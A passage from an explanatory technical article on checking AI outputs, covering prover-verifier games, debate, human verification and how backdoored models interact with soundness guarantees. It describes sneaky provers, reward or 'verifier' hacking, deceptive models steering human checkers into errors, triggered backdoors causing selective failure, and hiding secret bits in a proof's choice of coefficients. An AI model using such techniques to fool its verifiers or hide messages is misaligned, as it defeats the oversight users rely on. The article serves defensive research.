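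They tested the method on school mathematics, using Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover doing both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of the test problems, so the accuracy in the third row must be close to that in the second. This shows that the translator copies answers reliably, but not that its explanations are easy to check. Kim and Lee did not run a study with people. They report that the explanations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing arguments in the second round than in the first. They also suggest that the single prover may have done badly partly because it had no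 room to work through the problem before writing its proof.

Separating the solver from the translator creates a difficulty when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems. A translator that must keep the solver's answer then has to defend a false claim, which is the sneaky translator's role. In the theorem's version of the game, the translator gets a higher reward when it defends such claims convincingly. Kim and Lee changed the reward in their experiment to penalize very convincing defences of wrong answers.

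### Debate with a human judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and the verifier judges which one wins. The verifier no longer has to find the flaws in an argument, because the opposing model has a reason to point them out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this into a formal proof system in 2024. They treat the task as a long computation that sometimes needs a person's judgment, with the person serving as what theorists call an oracle. For example, deciding whether a 500-page contract is fair might take 1,000 judgments about single clauses, plus rules for combining them. One debater states all 1,000 judgments and the conclusion. The other disputes one judgment, and the person decides only that one. If the first debater misstated a judgment, a capable and honest opponent can expose it. If every judgment was stated correctly,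 the person will reject any challenge.

As Hammond and Adam-Day summarise the result, under suitable assumptions the verifier can check any polynomial-time computation by asking the person a constant number of questions, however many judgments the full computation would need. The verifier that organises the debate is an efficient program, so this part of the system can be proved sound.

The proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the person's judgments. Those judgments are part of the ground truth F*, so they are correct by definition. If the person would misjudge clause 312 when asked, the "correct" answer includes that mistake, and the debate can prove that answer.

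Experiments give debate moderate support. Several groups found that human or model judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. But Kenton and colleagues, whose study Hammond and Adam-Day describe, found only a limited improvement over a judge without debaters.

### When the person makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026 by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, drops the assumption that the human verifier is always right. A person reviews a claim by asking a language model for details and checking them one at a time. The person rejects the claim if a check fails and accepts it once the passed checks provide enough evidence.

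Let q be the greatest probability that a false claim passes one check when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the least probability that they do carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c·(1 − q).

If both numbers are the same for every check, a false claim passes n checks with probability at most q̄ⁿ. The theorem also covers checks that differ and questions that depend on earlier replies. It bounds the probability of ever accepting a false claim by a chosen level δ, whatever strategy the model uses.

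A test for matrix multiplication shows the effect of human error. To check whether A·B = C, the person picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A·(B·r) with C·r. This takes much less work than multiplying the matrices, and a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. The following table gives our own calculation for δ = 0.05, assuming that the model always replies adequately:

| Reliability of each check (c) | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
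|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 53% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 8% |

As a human verifier becomes less reliable, a few more checks are enough to maintain soundness, but completeness falls sharply because a single mistake can lead the verifier to reject a true claim.

Random checks are also only worthwhile if each one has a good enough chance of catching an error. In the paper's main example, a conference schedule has to satisfy a list of requirements, and a person checks one at random in each round. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, each check finds the problem with probability 1/20. Even a checker who makes no mistakes then needs 59 checks to reach δ = 0.05, while going through the whole list would take 20 and give certainty.

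The most demanding assumption is that c, the estimate of human reliability, holds for every reply the model could send. A model might present its evidence in a way that makes a person more likely to make a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite a study by Michael and colleagues in which many of the human judges' errors arose because a single adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A value of c measured with a cooperative model may therefore be too high for a deceptive one. The theorem holds against every prover only if c does too, and nobody can prove that c does when the verifier is a person.

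The paper doesn't estimate c, because its simulations used a second language model in place of the person. On two sets of difficult questions, the answers this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for some pairs of models but not all. The second model also rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was instructed to defend.

### Is average-case soundness enough?

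When the verifier is a learned model or a person, soundness always rests partly on tests or an assumption. Neither proves a limit on how often an untested prover could get a wrong answer accepted.

One response is to settle for average-case soundness. Instead of limiting the acceptance of wrong answers for every input and every prover, it fixes the distribution of inputs μ and a particular prover. Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts one of this prover's wrong answers. The earlier derivation still works, because it needs only the probability that an answer from this model is both wrong and accepted. If the model's verifiability is β, then

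Pr[correct] ≥ β − a.

An auditor can estimate a by collecting wrong answers from the model and counting how many the verifier accepts. If it accepts none of 3,000 independent wrong answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that a is below 0.1%. This works for questions without an exact specification, provided experts can recognise wrong answers after enough work. The estimate is valuable to a user who would otherwise have no check.

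A learned verifier can also withstand some selection for high scores. Kirchner and colleagues gave their verifiers sets of solutions, half of them wrong, and recorded whether the highest-scoring solution was correct. Verifiers from later rounds gave the highest score to a correct solution more often.

The objection is that a, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt, depends on the prover, and people optimise provers. If a = 0.1% and a model makes 1,000 independent wrong attempts at a problem, the verifier accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Repeating the protocol makes a sound verifier less likely to accept a wrong answer, but it doesn't help with a trained network that has a fixed blind spot, because the network will accept the same bad argument every time.

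Training puts much stronger pressure on a verifier than repeated attempts do. In each round of the 2024 experiment, the sneaky prover trained against a fixed verifier until its wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. A measurement of *a* from the start of the round would have been badly out of date by the end. This is reward hacking again, which Paradise calls "verifier hacking".

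The objection is weaker when the model is fixed before the audit, users' questions come from the same distribution as the audit's, and nobody uses the verifier's decisions to improve the model. Average-case soundness is then an ordinary statistical estimate and deserves as much trust as other test results. If training continues, a developer can use a second verifier only for the audit. But retraining the model whenever it fails the audit, and releasing the first version that passes, also selects for answers that exploit the second verifier's mistakes.

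## Whether the guarantee holds for a backdoored model

An audit of average-case soundness is informative only if users' questions resemble the audit's questions. An attacker can deliberately break this assumption by planting a backdoor in the model, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company may have built the model so that a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, guarantees approval. The company could then secretly sell this service to applicants.

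The main result of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test of the model can detect. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to accept the risk that it contains a backdoor. For one class of deep networks, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors that no test can reliably detect, even with unlimited computing power and access to all of the network's weights.

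### Checking the answer instead of the model

A user who can check each answer doesn't have to find the backdoor. Soundness limits how often the verifier (V) accepts a wrong answer from any prover, including a backdoored model. Amit and colleagues write in their abstract that "no model can convince V of the correctness of an incorrect output", and Paradise states soundness for any "lying prover". Both statements cover backdoored models without singling them out.

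The proof of soundness concerns only the verifier, so the verifier's designer can complete it before anyone trains a model, and nothing an attacker later hides in the weights can affect it. Soundness also holds if the attacker helps the model during the interaction, because it covers every prover, and the model and attacker together count as one. A wrong answer therefore passes with probability at most s, whether the backdoor is crude or undetectable.

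Shafi Goldwasser co-wrote both the backdoor paper and the self-proving models paper. She and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who also co-wrote the backdoor paper, taught the MIT course in which Paradise lectured. The course description, MIT CSAIL's *6.S976 / 18.S996 Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), calls cryptography "a playbook for building trust on untrusted platforms" and lists both average-case quality and worst-case correctness among its topics. The summary of a talk on the same theme, the Strachey Lecture *Privacy, Verification, Robustness* (2025), refers to platforms controlled by adversaries with limited computing power, a limit that interactive proofs don't need.

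Per-output proofs need an exact specification of a correct answer, which the bank's question lacks. A loan application doesn't determine whether the applicant will repay, so no verifier can check the prediction. If the bank had written rules that determined who gets a loan, a verifier could check each decision against them. Per-output proofs therefore protect a user who asks for a greatest common divisor, but not the bank in the example that motivated the research on undetectable backdoors.

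### When every answer is wrong

Soundness doesn't bound the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, and a backdoor can raise that chance to 100%. Suppose a trigger makes every answer wrong and the soundness error s is 1%. (This example and the calculations that follow are our own.) Out of 10,000 questions with the trigger, the verifier accepts at most 100 answers on average, but all of those are wrong.

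Acceptance is still evidence that an answer is correct, but how confident a user should be also depends on how often the model is right. If correct answers pass with probability 0.96 and wrong ones with probability at most 0.01, an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by at least 96. A user who gave the answer a 50% chance of being right should then be about 99% confident. If only one answer in 1,000 is right, the confidence after an acceptance may be as low as 9%, and if none is right, it should be zero. A user usually can't tell which case applies, because the trigger may be invisible to anyone but the attacker. The β − s bound doesn't help either, because it only bounds average correctness over inputs from μ, where triggers may be extremely rare.

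If a user asks again after each rejection, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer on a triggered input can rise to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 100 attempts. A program that automatically asks again until the verifier accepts can cause this without the user noticing.

Repeating the proof ten times for each answer solves this by cutting the soundness error from 10⁻² to 10⁻²⁰. The following table gives the greatest number of wrong answers that the verifier accepts on average, out of 10,000 questions that all carry the trigger:

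| Soundness error per answer | One attempt per question | Up to 100 attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | about 6,340 |
| 10⁻²⁰ (ten runs) | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an error of 10⁻²⁰, a model that made a million attempts per second would need about three million years on average to get a wrong answer accepted. Fewer runs are often enough. If a system makes a million attempts over its lifetime, six runs per answer keep the total risk below one in a million, because 10⁶ · 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁶.

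The problem disappears when s = 0, as it is for the GCD. An accepted answer is then correct no matter what the trigger does or how often the user has asked. A proof assistant such as Lean also has s = 0, apart from possible bugs in its software.

The soundness of proofs that rely on the Fiat–Shamir heuristic assumes limits on the prover's computing power. An attacker could search for a false proof before delivering the model and train the model to output it when the trigger appears, so the model itself would need hardly any computing power to produce it. The designer therefore has to choose security parameters large enough to make that search infeasible for whoever trains the model, as well as for the computer that runs it.

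### Failing on chosen inputs

A backdoored model can refuse to answer, or send an invalid proof, whenever the attacker wants it to, because soundness doesn't require a model to prove anything.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. A human auditor examines the returns that the model flags, and the rest pass. A backdoor could contain a secret whitelist of people whose returns always pass and a blacklist of people whose returns go to the auditor.

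Suppose the authority instead uses a self-proving model for a question with an exact legal answer, such as how much tax is due on the stated income. The authority requires a proof for each amount and sends every return without an accepted proof to a human. The whitelist no longer works, because the model would have to prove that a false amount is correct. But the blacklist still works. The model sends an invalid proof for everyone on it, the verifier correctly rejects the proofs, and those people get audited.

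Measuring verifiability is unlikely to reveal this, because verifiability is an average over inputs. If one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, a model that otherwise proves 96% of its answers still proves at least 95.99% of them. A tester would need about 15 million questions to distinguish this difference from chance, even if they knew the clean model's exact score. With a test set of 1,000 questions, there is a 90% chance that none carries the trigger. If one does, its rejection looks like the 40 or so others the tester expects.

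The harm depends on what the user does after a rejection. If the user falls back on an unverified answer, an attacker can use the backdoor to remove the protection on chosen inputs. Asking another model is safer. If the soundness error s is zero, the user can put the same question to several untrusted models and keep any answer that passes, so an attacker can block a verified answer only by making all of them fail. If s is positive, each extra model gives a wrong answer another chance to pass.

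### Choosing among correct answers

When a question has several correct answers, the attacker can influence which one the user gets. For example, a hospital's rules may allow thousands of rotas for the same month. A backdoored model could always pick one that gives a particular nurse the worst shifts, and every rota would come with a valid proof.

The choice can also affect security. Suppose a user asks for a large prime p for the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, with the prime factors of p − 1 as part of the proof. Many primes are correct answers, but if p − 1 has only small prime factors, an eavesdropper can recover the shared secret by a well-known method. A model could propose such a prime and still pass verification. The designer can rule this out by requiring p − 1 to have a large prime factor, but an attacker may know of another weakness that the specification doesn't cover. A more general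 defence is to allow only one correct answer, for example by asking for the first suitable prime above a random number that the user picks. The model then also has to prove that no number between the two qualifies.

A backdoor can also exploit approximate answers. With a tolerance of 5%, the verifier may accept any count of the primes below 1,000 from 160 to 176, when the true number is 168. A backdoored model could always err in the direction that suits the attacker, instead of in both directions as a model without a backdoor would. On a valuation of €10 million, the same tolerance would be worth up to €500,000 to the attacker.

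A model can even convey information through its choice of proof. For 212 and 159, the verifier accepts the coefficients (1 + 3t, −1 − 4t) for every integer t. By choosing among 16 values of t, a model could hide four bits of a secret in each proof. This matters if the model has access to confidential data and outsiders see the proofs. The user can prevent this leak by keeping the proofs private or by accepting only the smallest coefficients.

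### Statements and outputs that nobody checked

Mistaken formal statements already occur by accident, and an attacker can use a backdoor to produce them deliberately if the model writes the statement as well as the proof. When the input contains the trigger, the model could replace "the greatest common divisor" with "a common divisor" and prove that 1 is a common divisor of 212 and 159. The user therefore has to write the statement or get it from a source that the attacker doesn't control.

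The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the model produces besides the answer. An explanation beside a verified answer can be false. A model that can send emails or change files can do harm through those actions while still proving that every answer is correct. Soundness doesn't keep the user's question secret either, since the model has to read it.

### Conditions of use

The user needs a verifier that the attacker can't influence. Amit and colleagues call the verifier "the anchor of trust". If the company that trained the model also supplied the verifier, it could put the backdoor in the verifier instead. A verifier that the model wrote carries the same risk unless someone trustworthy has inspected the code. The verifier should also run where the model can't change it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification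 only for training or assumes that whoever checks the outputs does so correctly.

A verifier that uses randomness must draw new random numbers for each run and hide each one until the model has sent the message that the number will test. A programming mistake could break this rule even without an attack. If the verifier in the sumcheck example starts its random number generator from the same value every time, it will always draw the same numbers, say 5 and 7. A model trained on the verifier's decisions could then learn to write proofs of false claims that pass with these numbers. Reusing random numbers also makes repeating the check useless, because ten runs with the same numbers test no more than one run.

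The software around the verifier has to send it the user's original question and return exactly the answer it accepted. A valid proof that the GCD of 212 and 159 is 53 doesn't help a user who asked about 212 and 156, whose GCD is 4. A model that restates the question before answering could make this substitution. If a chat program lets the model write a closing summary, the summary could also give 51 after the verifier has accepted 53. The safest design copies the answer directly from the verifier's input to the user's screen.

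### What other safeguards certify

Researchers have developed several other ways of dealing with an untrusted model or its developer. They answer different questions, so a model can pass one check and still contain a backdoor:

| Safeguard | What it establishes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Per-output proof | this answer is correct | selective failure, harmful choice among correct answers |
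| Proof of inference | the stated model produced this output | a backdoor in the stated model |
| Proof of training | the developer followed the declared procedure | a harmful procedure or harmful declared data |
| Verified average accuracy | the model is usually right | wrong answers on rare inputs |
| Removal without detection | the attacker has almost no influence on the output | ordinary mistakes |

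### Proof of inference

A proof of inference shows that a provider ran a particular model on the user's input. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Each proof then shows that an output came from those weights. This stops a provider from charging for a large model while running a smaller one, or from swapping in different weights for selected users. But the weights may have contained a backdoor from the start. If a trigger makes the model answer 51 instead of 53, the proof is still valid, because the model did answer 51.

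*Sable* (2026) proves a language model's exact computation, bit for bit. It uses hash functions instead of live random challenges, so its soundness depends on the attacker's computing power. If the hash function behaves like a random one, an attacker who computes 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) hashes has at most about a one in 11 million chance of getting a false claim accepted.

When the weights are secret, the provider computes the commitment to them, and the user does not trust the provider. *Sable*'s proof of soundness assumes that all the weights lie within a permitted range, but a dishonest provider could commit to weights outside it. A separate proof, made once for each release of the model, would rule this out, but *Sable* does not implement one. It would take about 33 billion lookups, which check single values against a table, compared with 720 billion in one of the proofs of inference. Even with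 this addition, the commitment would show only that the weights had the right format, not that they were free of backdoors.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines a looser form of soundness, under which the verifier may accept an output whose distribution is close to the committed model's. "Correct" here means what the committed model would have produced. The verifier of a self-proving model accepts a correct answer from any source, so the answer doesn't need to be linked to particular weights.

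### Proof of training

An auditor can check how the developer trained the model instead of checking each run of the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a setting where the training algorithm is standardised and the developer proves that it followed the algorithm correctly. Some of their backdoors require tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so the proof has to cover those numbers too. The client could supply them, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest.

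The more serious difficulty is that this works only if the client is renting computing power. Many clients pay for expertise and want the developer to choose the method. Then there is no agreed procedure to check the training against, and the paper leaves the problem open. Proving that the training was done correctly would also take considerably more work than the training itself.

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that takes less computation but has no mathematical guarantee. After each training step, the developer reports the data, the settings and the new weights. The auditor starts from the weights before that step, recomputes only the update to the last layer or layers, and measures how far the result is from the developer's weights. If the distance exceeds a threshold based on honest runs, the auditor rejects the step.

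Seddik and colleagues tested the method on language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. With 10% poisoned examples in a training batch, one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, refused 56% of harmless requests that carried the trigger, up from 0.2% before the attack. They report that their check reliably detects poisoning at this rate and takes about a third as long as a training step. An attacker who stays below the threshold may still escape detection. The check finds only differences between the declared and the actual training, so a developer who declares poisoned data will pass unless the auditor recognises the data as harmful.

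### Verifying average accuracy

Other protocols let a model's owner prove claims about its average behaviour. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) reduces the work an auditor must do to check such claims. In the simplest version, the auditor draws a large sample of inputs, and the owner reports whether the model did well on each one. The auditor checks that the reports add up to the claimed score, then re-evaluates a small random selection of the inputs.

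For example, to detect a score inflated by one percentage point, the auditor needs a sample of about 10,000 inputs (ignoring constant factors) but doesn't have to evaluate the model on all of them. If the owner misreported 1% of the results, 300 random checks find at least one false report with 95% probability. In general, for a gap g between acceptable and unacceptable claims, the owner evaluates about 1/g² inputs and the auditor only about 1/g.

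These protocols apply to fairness, harmlessness and usefulness as well as accuracy. They don't need an exact specification, because people can score the outputs. Couteau and colleagues also allow the owner's and the auditor's judges to disagree, as long as g is more than twice the average disagreement. The protocols can therefore handle many questions that self-proving models can't. But a trigger that appears in one input in a million changes the average score by at most 0.0001 percentage points, which is far too little for such an audit to detect.

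*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) studies PAC-verification, in which an untrusted learner proves that its model's average error is close to the lowest achievable within a given class of models. Even a learner with unlimited computing power is unlikely to get a much worse model accepted. For functions that depend on only k bits of the input, the verifier needs about 2ᵏ random examples, however long the input is. The guarantee is again an average, here over uniformly random inputs.

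The comparison can be far more precise with two competing provers. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. Testing a prediction takes an elaborate laboratory experiment. Two provers, at least one of them honest, report what the models predict and what the correct results are. If they disagree about a value, the researcher checks that value and then relies on the prover that was right, so one experiment is enough.

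For right-or-wrong answers and uniformly random inputs, their protocol selects, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, where the researcher can make ε as small as they like. If one model never makes a mistake, the chosen model must also have an error rate of zero. In principle, this would exclude a model with a backdoor on a single input. However, the honest prover may have to examine an exponential number of inputs unless it already knows enough about the models. Canetti and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general, under standard assumptions about hard computational problems.

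### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their method to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. They build on a technique from the 1980s for correcting programs that are usually right. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong results for some inputs, possibly including 27 + 58. Instead of asking for this sum directly, the user picks a random number, say 41, and makes three requests:

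1. P computes 27 + 41 = 68.
2. P computes 58 − 41 = 17.
3. P computes 68 + 17 = 85.

The random number cancels out, so the result is 27 + 58. But the program almost certainly never received that question, so a backdoor triggered by it stays inactive. If P is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, it answers all three requests correctly about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and taking the majority result reduces the chance of a wrong result to about 1%.

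The paper extends this idea to machine-learning models whose correct labels are close to certain mathematical functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. Its method treats the model as a black box and assumes nothing about it that the method can't check directly. It does make assumptions about the task, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

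Adding random noise to the input is a simpler but weaker defence. It relies on the model behaving well on most inputs near the user's, and an attacker can corrupt the model's behaviour on all of them. The new method sends the model inputs that each look like a random sample from the ordinary input distribution, where a model with high average accuracy must usually be right.

The resulting prediction is accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, but it may still be wrong for a particular input. A self-proving model lets the user detect a wrong answer, but it doesn't supply the right answer in its place. Removal also tolerates noisy labels, so it could help with a prediction such as credit risk if the labels nearly follow one of these functions. For tasks with a suitable structure, randomising the questions could also protect a self-proving model's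 user from selective failure, since the model's failures couldn't depend on which question the user wanted answered.

### Backdoors planted through training data

The 2022 result concerns attackers who control the training process, but many attackers can only add poisoned examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker can't use poisoned labels to install a trigger rule that a defender can't learn.

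In a poisoning attack, the attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as normal, and trains the model to react differently to them. The attack succeeds if the model also reacts correctly to new inputs, which means that training has learned the trigger rule from the labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. So if a rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, poisoning can't install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, since it can enter the weights only through the labels.

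Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules with the same form but different kinds of secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together with the number of examples. Both stayed at chance when finding the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

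Kaneko's result doesn't contradict Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, whose backdoors don't rely on poisoned labels. It doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor into the weights, manipulate the randomness of training or tailor the training inputs to a secret key. A client who distrusts the company that trained the model therefore can't rely on it.

The result is also about reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender needs the model's weights and a representative set of inputs already labelled as triggers or normal. Kaneko notes that such examples usually come from deliberate attacks on the model or from investigations after an incident. A user with a sound verifier needs no examples of the trigger and can reject a wrong answer the first time the backdoor produces one.
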